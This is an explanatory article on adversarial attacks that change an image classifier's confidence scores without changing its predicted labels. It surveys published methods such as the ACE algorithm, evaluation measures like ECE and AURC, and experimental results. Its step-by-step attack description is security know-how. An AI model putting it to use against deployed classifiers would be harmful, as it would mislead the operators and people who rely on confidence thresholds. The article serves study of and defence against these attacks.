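# Adversarial attacks that corrupt a classifier's confidence without changing its predictions

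## What does it mean to attack a classifier's confidence but not its label?

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object, or a scan as healthy or diseased. Most neural network classifiers also return a number for how confident the prediction is, which people and other programs use to decide which answers to accept and which to check. Researchers have known since about 2013 that small deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network return the wrong class. A label-preserving attack makes equally small changes, but it alters the confidence and keeps the class the same. The error rate therefore stays the same, so checking accuracy doesn't reveal that the attacker has altered the confidence people and programs rely on.

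### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw number per class, its logit. Logits can take any value, so the network passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability for class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_k$, and the confidence score is usually that largest value. For example, if the logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier predicts class one with 84% confidence. If an attacker alters the input so that the logits become 3, 2.8 and 1, the probabilities become roughly 0.51, 0.42 and 0.07. The classifier still predicts class one, but with 51% confidence, and a program that uses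 only the label receives the same output in both cases.

Some systems measure uncertainty in other ways. Predictive entropy depends on how spread out all the probabilities are, while the confidence score uses only the largest. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. A deep ensemble uses disagreement between several separately trained networks instead.

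The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs on which they tie for the highest score. Neither class can have more than half the probability there, and because softmax changes smoothly, the top score is also low for nearby inputs. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, therefore treat the softmax score as a measure of how far an input lies from the boundary. The measure is rough because how fast the score rises away from the boundary depends on how steeply the logits change around the input, which varies between inputs.

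### What people do with the score

The most natural use of a confidence score is to take it at face value, and that works only if the classifier is calibrated: of the predictions made at 80%, about 80% are right. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, write the condition as

$$P(y = k \mid p_k(x) = q) = q$$

where $k$ is the predicted class and $y$ the true one. This is a property of groups of predictions, since any single answer is either right or wrong. It is also a property of a particular supply of inputs. A developer who finds good calibration on a test set has learned about inputs like those in the test set, and an input that an adversary has adjusted is not one of them.

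The other common use is selective prediction, in which the system answers only when the score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person or declines them. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its error rate is about 5% when it answers every input and about 0.5% when it can decline the 20% on which it is least confident.

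Ranking inputs for selective prediction depends only on the order of the confidence scores. An attacker who raised every score with the same increasing function would ruin the calibration but leave the order intact. A user with a fixed threshold would still accept far more answers. Damage to the order is worse in one respect, because moving the threshold cannot repair it.

### The ordinary adversarial example

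An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Attackers and defenders normally agree on a norm to measure the size of the change. The $L_0$ norm counts the altered pixels, $L_2$ is straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.005 lets each pixel change by slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps between black and white.

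The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). During training, a loss function $L$ measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient of that loss gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. FGSM takes the gradient with respect to the input $x$ instead:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output and $y$ the true label. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and the method moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel would raise it more. In real networks the loss is curved, so one large step often overshoots or otherwise misses the largest increase available.

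Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

The projection pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, and the search usually begins at a random point inside the allowed region. PGD remains the standard gradient-based attack, according to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). Both methods work on any quantity that has a gradient. If an attacker replaces the loss with the confidence score, the same steps raise confidence, and reversing their sign lowers it.

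Computing that gradient requires the model's weights, which only a white-box attacker has. A black-box attacker must rely on queries or a substitute model. A substitute can work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a change that fools one network often fools another trained separately. In their black-box tests, Galil and El-Yaniv used only the target's predicted labels and computed gradients on ten ResNet50 networks of their own. Obadinma and colleagues used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, so it needs the target's probabilities as well as its labels. Returning only labels therefore blocks Square Attack but not the attack that uses substitutes.

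Some attacks change the model or its training data instead of the input. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that someone can construct network weights that change the confidence at will on a chosen region of inputs without changing the model's other outputs. The attacker in this case is whoever supplies the model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes an attack that tampers with the training data to lower the entropy of predictions while maintaining accuracy on familiar data.

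### Holding the label still

Write $\kappa(x)$ for the confidence score and $\hat{y}(x)$ for the predicted label. An attacker who wants to lower confidence solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \kappa(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ \hat{y}(x+\delta) = \hat{y}(x)$$

and one who wants to raise it replaces the minimum with a maximum. The second condition is what makes the attack label-preserving. It concerns the predicted label, whether or not that label is true: a right answer stays right, a wrong answer stays wrong, and accuracy is the same on every single input as well as on average.

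Keeping the label unchanged limits attacks that lower confidence much more than attacks that raise it. Raising confidence preserves the label almost automatically, because no other class can overtake the predicted class once it holds more than half the probability. Lowering confidence pushes the input towards the decision boundary, and too large a step flips the label. When that happens, Galil and El-Yaniv halve the step until the original label returns. In their black-box test on ResNet50 with a budget of 0.05, the average change after this adjustment was only about 0.021, so a good part of a large budget goes unused.

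A confidence attack can also succeed with a smaller change to the input than a label attack needs. To flip a label, the attacker must move the input across the decision boundary, but a confidence attack can do damage before the input gets there. Moving a secure prediction right up to the boundary would take nearly as large a change as flipping its label, but the attacker rarely has to go that far. Galil and El-Yaniv count an attack as partly successful if it lifts the confidence of one wrong answer above that of one right answer. Their example uses two pictures that EfficientNet, another image network, labels as tanks. One is a tank and scores high, and the other is a pair of binoculars and scores low. After the attack, the labels are the same but the binoculars score higher than the tank. Any confidence threshold that excludes the binoculars now excludes the tank too.

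### What the attacker wants, and what that takes

An overconfidence attack raises the classifier's confidence score on every input it alters, so wrong answers pass thresholds that should have stopped them. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) class this as harm to the system's integrity. An underconfidence attack lowers the score, so correct answers look doubtful. The people who check doubtful cases then get more work than they can handle, and the system stops being useful, which is harm to its availability.

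Neither attack needs the true labels. Each one pushes confidence in the same direction for every input, and the only label it uses is the one the model predicts. This makes the attacks practical for someone without expertise in the subject, who couldn't tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one.

The harm these attacks do depends on the classifier's accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, pushing all its scores to 100% creates a gap of five points between confidence and accuracy, while pushing them down to 50% creates a gap of 45. Lowering the scores was also easier than raising them in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), for a very small Bayesian network (one that keeps a distribution over its weights instead of fixed values).

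An attacker who wants to reverse the order of the scores has to lower confidence on correct predictions and raise it on wrong ones. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack aims to do this, and Obadinma and colleagues call their version the maximum miscalibration attack. It does the most damage but requires the most from the attacker, who must know whether the classifier got each input right. Galil and El-Yaniv concede that this requirement is a weakness in large-scale attacks. They suggest that the attacker could use a more accurate model to judge which predictions are correct, though when that model is mistaken, the attack can improve the ordering. They also point out that some attackers do not care whether predictions are correct. Someone who wants a certain label to be accepted can raise confidence wherever the classifier predicts it and lower confidence elsewhere.

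Obadinma and colleagues add a random confidence attack, which draws a target score for each input and pushes the real score towards it. The attack needs no true labels, and it may be harder to notice because the resulting scores look more ordinary than scores that are all near 100%. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) observe that each of these aims amounts to raising some scores and lowering others. A defender who knows the lowest and highest uncertainty that an attacker can reach on each input within the budget therefore has a range that covers all of them.

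### How confidence became the target

Researchers in this field first used uncertainty as a defence. In 2017 several groups proposed using a model's uncertainty about its inputs to detect adversarial examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each image through a network 50 times with dropout on, measured the variance of the outputs, and combined it with an estimate of how close the image lay to the training data. They report a ROC-AUC, a detection score where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, of 92.6% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) used Gaussian processes, a family of models with uncertainty built in, and found that even crude uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios.

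Feinman and colleagues had already found that a classifier can appear certain about an image deep inside the wrong class. When their iterative attack stopped as soon as a CIFAR-10 image changed class, the dropout uncertainty was higher than for the original image in 83% of cases. When the attack continued well past the boundary, the uncertainty was higher in 4% of cases.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then tested ten detectors, including the dropout detector. Against two older, weaker attacks on MNIST, the dropout detector caught 96% of adversarial examples with fewer than 1% false alarms. (The 2023 paper by Ledda and colleagues mistakenly gives that figure for CIFAR-10.) Against Carlini and Wagner's own stronger attack, which was not yet designed to evade the detector, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

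Carlini and Wagner next attacked the detector. They first included the variance directly in the objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then sampled several fixed copies of the network with different units switched off, and searched for one change that made all the copies agree on the same wrong label, which keeps the variance low. This worked 98% of the time but required larger changes. The average $L_2$ change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, close to what a person would notice, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where it stayed invisible. They judged dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken.

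Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, made the same requirement explicit by searching for the smallest change to an input that gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.95 and uncertainty no higher than on the original. They ran the search on a Gaussian process classifier, whose smoother surface makes it easier. The resulting examples also fooled a Bayesian neural network, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. The tasks were small, with two classes each and 750 training samples for the Gaussian process, so the result is better evidence that such inputs exist than of how common they are.

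All of this work still aimed at a wrong label, which took most of the effort. Ledda and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that as an attack moves an input towards another class, the variance first rises, while the copies disagree, and falls only once the wrong class dominates. An attacker who does not want the label to change can skip moving the input to another class and push it further into the class it already has.

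Which paper did this first depends on whether the attack must explicitly keep the label unchanged. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked uncertainty a year before Galil and El-Yaniv and claim to be the first. They targeted Dirichlet-based models, which estimate uncertainty in a single pass by outputting a distribution over possible class probabilities. Their attacks made familiar data look unfamiliar and the reverse, and the condition they state limits how far the altered input can be from the original. Early in 2021, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, also increased uncertainty, as estimated with dropout, but did so to cause misclassification. Galil and El-Yaniv's algorithm explicitly requires the label to stay the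 same, and they applied it to ordinary softmax classifiers, ensembles and dropout models. Obadinma and colleagues later named Galil and El-Yaniv as the first to identify the problem, while *The Confidence Trap* traces it to the Dirichlet work.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) extends this constraint to systems with no single label to preserve. Its attack changes only the confidence attached to a generated answer and leaves the whole answer identical byte for byte.

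## How is the damage measured, and what do the measures miss?

Accuracy stays the same under a label-preserving attack, so the damage has to be measured from the confidence scores. Some measures compare the scores with how often the classifier is right, while others depend on whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. An attack can do great damage by one standard and none by the other, so how serious it looks depends partly on the measure.

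A small example lets readers check by hand how the measures differ. A ten-class classifier labels ten inputs. It gets eight right, each with confidence 0.90, and two wrong, each with confidence 0.40. Some measures also need the probabilities of the other nine classes, so the example assumes that those classes share the remaining probability equally.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers there:

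$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and the bins usually have equal width. With ten bins, the eight correct predictions fall into one bin, where accuracy is 1 and average confidence is 0.90, so the gap is 0.10. The two incorrect ones fall into another, where accuracy is 0 and average confidence is 0.40, so the gap is 0.40. Weighting the gaps by 0.8 and 0.2 gives an ECE of 0.16.

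The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) calibration error, which takes its name from a statistical test that compares two distributions, needs no bins. Write $\kappa_i$ for the confidence score on input $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method sorts the predictions from the lowest score to the highest, keeps a running total of $c_i - \kappa_i$, and records the furthest that the total gets from zero:

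$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_{i}\ \Bigl|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \le i} (c_j - \kappa_j)\Bigr|$$

In the example, the total falls to −0.08 after the two wrong answers and returns to zero over the eight right ones, so the KS error is 0.08. That is half the ECE, because overconfidence at low scores cancels underconfidence at high scores. If a classifier is overconfident at every score, or underconfident at every score, nothing cancels and the two measures roughly agree. Obadinma and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.361 and a KS error of 0.362 after an underconfidence attack on a network trained on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs.

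### Scoring each prediction separately

The Brier score is a mean squared error. Its top-label version uses only the confidence score:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - \kappa_i)^2$$

This is 0.04 in the example. The multi-class version adds up the squared differences between each class's probability and its target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It gives 0.22 for the same ten predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv use the multi-class version, while *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) uses the top-label one, so the two papers' Brier scores are not directly comparable.

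The Brier score splits into two parts. If $w_s$ is the share of predictions that have score $s$, and $a_s$ is the accuracy among them, then

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{top}} = \underbrace{\sum_s w_s (s - a_s)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_s w_s\, a_s(1-a_s)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration part is zero when each score matches the accuracy at that score. The refinement part is zero when the predictions at each score are all right or all wrong, and it grows as the scores become less useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

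Negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gave the true class. The NLL in the example is 0.63. NLL has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can account for most of the average. An input whose true class gets a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the total, and one whose true class gets 0.0001 adds 9.2.

### Measuring the order of the scores

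To write coverage and selective risk as formulas, let $g_i$ be 1 for inputs whose score exceeds the threshold $\theta$ and 0 for the rest:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} g_i \qquad\qquad r = \frac{\sum_i (1-c_i)\,g_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Lowering the threshold step by step gives a selective risk for each coverage, and the plot of one against the other is the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, the AURC, is the average selective risk. If $r_n$ is the error rate among the $n$ predictions with the highest scores,

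$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n$$

In the example, the first eight values of $r_n$ are zero, the ninth is 1/9 and the tenth is 2/10, so the AURC is about 0.03. Many papers multiply the AURC by 1,000.

AURC also depends on accuracy. With an error rate $e$ and a large test set, ordering the predictions at random gives an AURC of $e$. The best order gives $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$ and the worst gives $e(1 - \ln e)$, which for a 20% error rate are about 0.02 and 0.52. A difference in AURC between two classifiers with different accuracies can therefore reflect accuracy as well as the quality of their confidence scores. A label-preserving attack leaves $e$ unchanged, so any change in a classifier's AURC after the attack comes from the order alone. The worst possible AURC also shows how close an attack came to the maximum damage. For EfficientNetB0, an image network with a 22.3% error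 rate on the ImageNet photograph collection, it is about 0.56, and the strongest white-box attack by Galil and El-Yaniv raised the AURC to 0.55.

### Three attacks on the same ten predictions

Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate, and three attacks change its confidence scores without changing its predictions. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the scores of right answers to 0.55 and raises those of wrong answers to 0.95. A second attack moves every score to 0.80. A third raises all the scores but keeps their order, with right answers at 0.95 and wrong ones at 0.85.

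| Scores (right / wrong) | ECE | KS | Top-label Brier | NLL | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack (0.90 / 0.40) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Order reversed (0.55 / 0.95) | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.52 | 0.49 |
| All equal (0.80 / 0.80) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| All raised, order kept (0.95 / 0.85) | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Every measure gets worse when the attacker reverses the order of the scores. When the attacker sets every score to 0.80, however, ECE and the KS error improve to zero. The scores are calibrated because the classifier is right 80% of the time, but they no longer help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score quadruples, and its new value comes entirely from the refinement part. This attacker also needs no true labels, only a good estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

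In one respect, making the scores equal does more lasting harm than reversing them. Reversed scores still separate right predictions from wrong ones perfectly, so the refinement part stays zero, and a defender who had true labels for a sample of the attacked inputs could learn to undo the reversal. Once all the scores are equal, no rule that uses the score alone can tell right predictions from wrong ones.

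The AURC of 0.20 for equal scores assumes that the evaluator breaks ties at random. Galil and El-Yaniv define AURC on the assumption that no two scores are equal, and a program that leaves ties in the order of the test file could report anything from 0.03 to 0.49 here. Ties can occur in practice because an overconfidence attack can push many scores so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to the same number.

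Raising the confidence scores without changing their order does not change the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). But a system that accepts scores above 0.8 now accepts all ten inputs instead of only the eight classified correctly, until its operator raises the threshold to 0.9.

### The largest possible ECE

Obadinma and colleagues prove that an attacker who leaves the labels alone can raise ECE to at most $1 - q/K$, where $q$ is the classifier's accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. One way to see this starts from the fact that errors in opposite directions within a bin can only cancel. ECE is therefore never larger than the average distance between $c_i$ and $\kappa_i$ over single predictions:

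$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |c_i - \kappa_i|$$

For a right answer this distance is $1 - \kappa_i$. The largest of $K$ probabilities that add up to one cannot be below $1/K$, so the distance is at most $1 - 1/K$. For a wrong answer the distance is $\kappa_i$, which is at most 1. Weighting these by the shares of right and wrong answers gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

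An attacker reaches the bound by giving every right answer a score of $1/K$ and every wrong answer a score of 1, if the two scores fall in different bins. All the classes tie at exactly $1/K$, so in practice the attacker has to keep the score of each right answer slightly above it. The bound is 0.92 in the ten-input example.

The same reasoning gives limits on ECE for attacks that push every score in one direction. ECE is $1 - q$ (0.20 in the example) if every score reaches 1, and $q - 1/K$ (0.70) if every score falls to $1/K$.

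With many classes the bound is close to 1, and real attacks stay well below it. Obadinma and colleagues attacked a network with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The bound is 0.99, and the ECE they reached was 0.61. Their attack's objective is probably a bigger reason for the shortfall than the limited number of iterations, which is the explanation they give. To lower confidence, the attack shrinks the gap between the top class and the runner-up, and it stops once they are nearly level. The top score is then about 0.5 or somewhat less, far above the 0.01 used in the bound. With right answers at 0.5 and wrong ones at 1, ECE would be $1 - q/2$, or 0.56, close to the measured 0.61. They also found that ECE levelled off after about 500 iterations, so running the attack longer would not have helped much.

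### How the bins change the answer

The number of bins can determine whether an attack shows up in ECE. With two bins split at 0.5, the ten predictions have an ECE of 0.16 before the attack that reverses their order and 0.17 after it. With ten bins, ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.55. The attack moves right answers to 0.55 and wrong ones to 0.95, so with two bins they all fall in the upper one, where underconfidence and overconfidence offset each other. With a single bin, ECE is 0 before the attack because average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80.

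Using too many bins causes the opposite error. A bin with one prediction has an accuracy of 0 or 1, which nearly always differs from the prediction's score. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gave scores that differed only slightly from 0.80, and each prediction had its own bin, ECE would be about 0.32. Obadinma and colleagues use 15 equal-width bins. Emde and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions in their attack tests, which avoids nearly empty bins. Some implementations, including the one in Ledda and colleagues' 2024 paper, replace the average score in each bin with the bin's midpoint. With ten bins, that changes the ECE of the all-0.80 case from 0 to 0.05.

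Small changes to scores near the edge of a bin can make ECE jump. Suppose half of a classifier's answers are right with a score of 0.501 and half are wrong with a score of 0.499. If a bin edge lies at 0.5, ECE is about 0.50. Raising the scores of the wrong answers by 0.002 puts all the answers into one bin, and ECE drops almost to zero. The Brier score hardly changes.

For the same reason, the attack that raises the Brier score the most may not raise ECE the most. To maximise the Brier score, an attacker takes one input at a time and lowers the confidence of each right answer, or raises that of each wrong answer, as far as the budget allows. Suppose the budget lets the attacker lower the confidence of the eight right answers to 0.55 and raise that of the two wrong answers to 0.55. Doing both puts all ten answers in the same bin and gives an ECE of 0.25. Raising the confidence of the wrong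 answers only to 0.49 leaves them in the bin below and gives an ECE of 0.46. Emde and colleagues therefore treat the worst case for ECE, which they call the certified calibration error, as a joint problem over all the inputs.

### When an attack improves ECE

An overconfidence attack can lower ECE if the classifier was underconfident before the attack. In one test by Obadinma and colleagues, a ResNet-50 was right 96.6% of the time on Caltech-101, with an average confidence of 93.6%. The attack raised its average confidence to 99.2%, from 3.0 points below its accuracy to 2.6 points above it, and ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.028. A vision transformer was 96.1% accurate on the same data, with an average confidence of 82.5%. The attack raised that to 88.1% and lowered ECE from 0.137 to 0.081.

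Networks trained on perturbed inputs to resist label-flipping attacks tend to be underconfident, and the effect can be much larger in them. Emde and colleagues raised the confidence of such a network on ImageNet without changing its predictions. Its calibration error fell from 9.03% to 0.91% with a perturbation budget of 2/255, but was 3.42% with a budget of 3/255, as would be expected if the stronger attack pushed average confidence above accuracy.

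Wrong answers gain confidence in these attacks too, so an operator who watches ECE alone could take a harmful attack for an improvement.

Ledda and colleagues deal with part of this problem by dropping the absolute value from ECE, so that the result shows the direction of the error:

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)$$

Positive values mean underconfidence and negative values overconfidence. The formula in their paper subtracts in the opposite order, but their text and tables follow this convention. The ResNet-50 above would go from about +0.030 to −0.026, and the change of sign shows that the attack turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

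When signed ECE uses the average score in each bin, as it does here, the weighted gaps add up to overall accuracy minus overall average confidence, so the choice of bins has no effect. However, signed ECE is zero whenever calibration errors in opposite directions balance. For the ten predictions, it is zero before any attack, although ordinary ECE is 0.16. Neither measure can replace the other, so both need to be reported.

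### The range an attacker can reach

All the measures so far describe one set of scores, and so one attack. Ledda and colleagues propose measuring how far an attacker could move the uncertainty on each input. They use predictive entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln K$ when all classes are equal. The uncertainty span of an input is the highest entropy that an attacker can reach within the budget, $H^{\uparrow}$, minus the lowest, $H^{\downarrow}$. Over a whole test set they report the mean uncertainty span (MUS) and the mean squared uncertainty span (MSUS):

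$$\mathrm{MUS} = \mathbb{E}\left[H^{\uparrow} - H^{\downarrow}\right] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MSUS} = \mathbb{E}\left[(H^{\uparrow} - H^{\downarrow})^2\right]$$

MSUS, the squared version, gives more weight to inputs with large spans. If every input has a span of 0.5, MUS is 0.5 and MSUS is 0.25. If half the inputs have a span of 0 and the other half have a span of 1, MUS is still 0.5, but MSUS is also 0.5.

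Because the span ignores the true labels, it cannot be used to tell whether an attack would damage calibration or the order of the scores. Predictions with the same confidence can also have different entropies. In a ten-class problem, a prediction with 50% confidence has an entropy of 0.69 if one other class has the remaining half, and 1.79 if the other nine classes share it equally. The maximum entropy is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand, so a span measured on CIFAR-10 is not comparable with one measured on ImageNet until each is divided by its maximum entropy, $\ln K$.

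The searches for the highest and lowest entropy do not require the predicted label to stay the same, so the span can include increases in uncertainty that a label-preserving attacker could not use. The searches may also miss the true extremes, which makes the measured span too small. Ledda and colleagues use 150 steps of projected gradient descent, and a network can appear to have a small span because its gradients guide the search poorly. They mark the smallest span in their CIFAR-10 ranking as unreliable for this reason.

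### Matching the measure to the use

If people read the score as a probability, for example to price a loan, calibration matters most. ECE and its signed version show the size and direction of the error, and the Brier score reveals when scores are calibrated but useless. For a system with a fixed threshold, comparing coverage and selective risk at that threshold before and after the attack measures the damage more directly. With a threshold of 0.8, reversing the order of the ten predictions leaves only two accepted answers, both wrong, which neither ECE nor AURC shows.

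A hospital that always sends the least confident 20% of scans to a doctor depends only on the order of the scores, so the relevant measure is selective risk at 80% coverage. AURC is useful for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a coverage, but because it averages over coverages, it can hide the risk at the one users eventually choose. In Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box test on VGG16, another image network, a budget of 0.05 produced a worse AURC than a budget of 0.005, but the smaller budget caused a higher error rate for users who accepted more than 60% of the inputs.

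AURC also counts all mistakes equally, since it uses only whether each answer was right. If some mistakes are worse than others, as when a borrower defaults on a large loan rather than a small one, the confidence ranking among the wrong answers also matters. An evaluator then has to replace the error count with the actual loss.

All these measures except the uncertainty span need true labels, which an operator often gets late or never. A lender may learn only years later whether a borrower defaulted. In the meantime the operator can track the average confidence, but the attack that made every score equal left that average unchanged at 0.80. Only the spread of the scores would have revealed the change. Where labels arrive promptly, Emde and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems may withdraw a model when its calibration figures look abnormal, so an attacker could damage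 calibration simply to get the model shut down.

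## How do the attacks work, and how much harm do they do to ordinary classifiers?

Most of the evidence on ordinary image classifiers comes from two attacks. The first, by Galil and El-Yaniv, takes a single step along the gradient of the confidence score to disrupt the order of the scores. The second, by Obadinma and colleagues, makes many small changes to the image to create a gap between confidence and accuracy. Both were tested on networks from 2014 to 2021. Newer work has done more to improve the attacks than to test them on newer classifiers.

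### One step along the gradient

Galil and El-Yaniv call their attack ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation. For each image it works as follows.

1. Ask the target network for its predicted label $\hat{y}$.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence score for $\hat{y}$ with respect to the pixels, and keep only its sign: $\eta = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x))$. A white-box attacker uses the target network for this, and a black-box attacker uses substitutes.
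3. If the prediction is right, move to $\tilde{x} = x - \epsilon\eta$, which should lower the confidence. If it is wrong, move to $\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\eta$, which should raise it.
4. Ask for the label of $\tilde{x}$. If the label is still $\hat{y}$, stop and return $\tilde{x}$. Otherwise halve $\epsilon$ and repeat from step 3, up to 15 times in all. If every attempt changes the label, return the original image.

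The attack computes the gradient once, so halving the step only moves the image back along the same line. It needs at most 16 labels from the target. It checks the altered image's label but not its confidence score, so it can return an image whose confidence has moved in the wrong direction.

### What one step does to ImageNet classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, are calculated from the networks' error rates and the formulas for random and worst ordering.

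| Network | No attack | Black-box, 0.0005 | Black-box, 0.005 | Black-box, 0.05 | White-box, 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 | 555.4 | 240 | 582 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 69.1 | 78.8 | 185.1 | 300.9 | 553.3 | 223 | 558 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 317.8 | 624.8 | 282 | 638 |
| DenseNet161 | 66.8 | 81.0 | 209.8 | 359.7 | 521.6 | 229 | 566 |
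| VGG16 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 207.8 | 298.2 | 572.3 | 265 | 617 |

The attacks left each network's accuracy unchanged, at 76.01% for ResNet50. With the largest black-box budget, the confidence scores of all five networks ranked their answers worse than a random shuffle would have. With a budget of 0.005, this was true only of ResNet50. The other four networks' scores had lost most of their value for ranking but were still better than random.

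The attacks probably harmed ResNet50 most because the attackers' ten substitutes were also ResNet50 networks. The smallest budget doubled its AURC but raised that of the other four networks by only 14% to 21%. ResNet50's rise from 69.9 to 456.6 therefore applies to an attacker who guesses the target's design correctly, and the other networks' results are a better guide for one who does not.

With white-box access, meaning full access to the network, ACE brought all five networks to between 92% and 99% of the worst possible AURC on a budget of 0.005. EfficientNetB0 gets 22.3% of the images wrong, and after the attack nearly all of those errors were among its most confident predictions. A cautious user who accepted only the most confident 20% of its predictions would have received almost nothing but mistakes.

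The same white-box attack also worsened VGG16's other measures, raising its negative log-likelihood from 1.07 to 4.00 and its Brier score from 0.37 to 0.70.

The results for the smallest budgets matter only if the attacker can feed numbers directly into the network. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so saving the image would erase it by rounding. The same applies to the white-box budget of 0.00005 that Galil and El-Yaniv also tried. A budget of 0.005 is slightly more than one step, so much of the change would survive in a saved file.

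### Why a larger budget sometimes does less harm

The best possible attack can never get weaker as the budget grows, because a larger budget gives the attacker more options. ACE, however, sometimes gets weaker with a larger budget. For MobileNetV2 at 60% coverage, the black-box attack caused a higher error rate with a budget of 0.005 than with 0.05. For ResNet50, the negative log-likelihood was 2.62 with the smaller budget and 2.49 with the larger.

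Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the effect may be inherent to black-box attacks of this kind, or that too big a step may move many images in the wrong direction. Another of their results favours the second explanation. In a white-box test on MobileNetV2, where the confidence score came from the variance of repeated dropout runs, the smaller budget did more harm, with an AURC of 624 at 0.005 and 445 at 0.05. The attacker had access to the real network in this test, so imperfect substitutes cannot be the cause.

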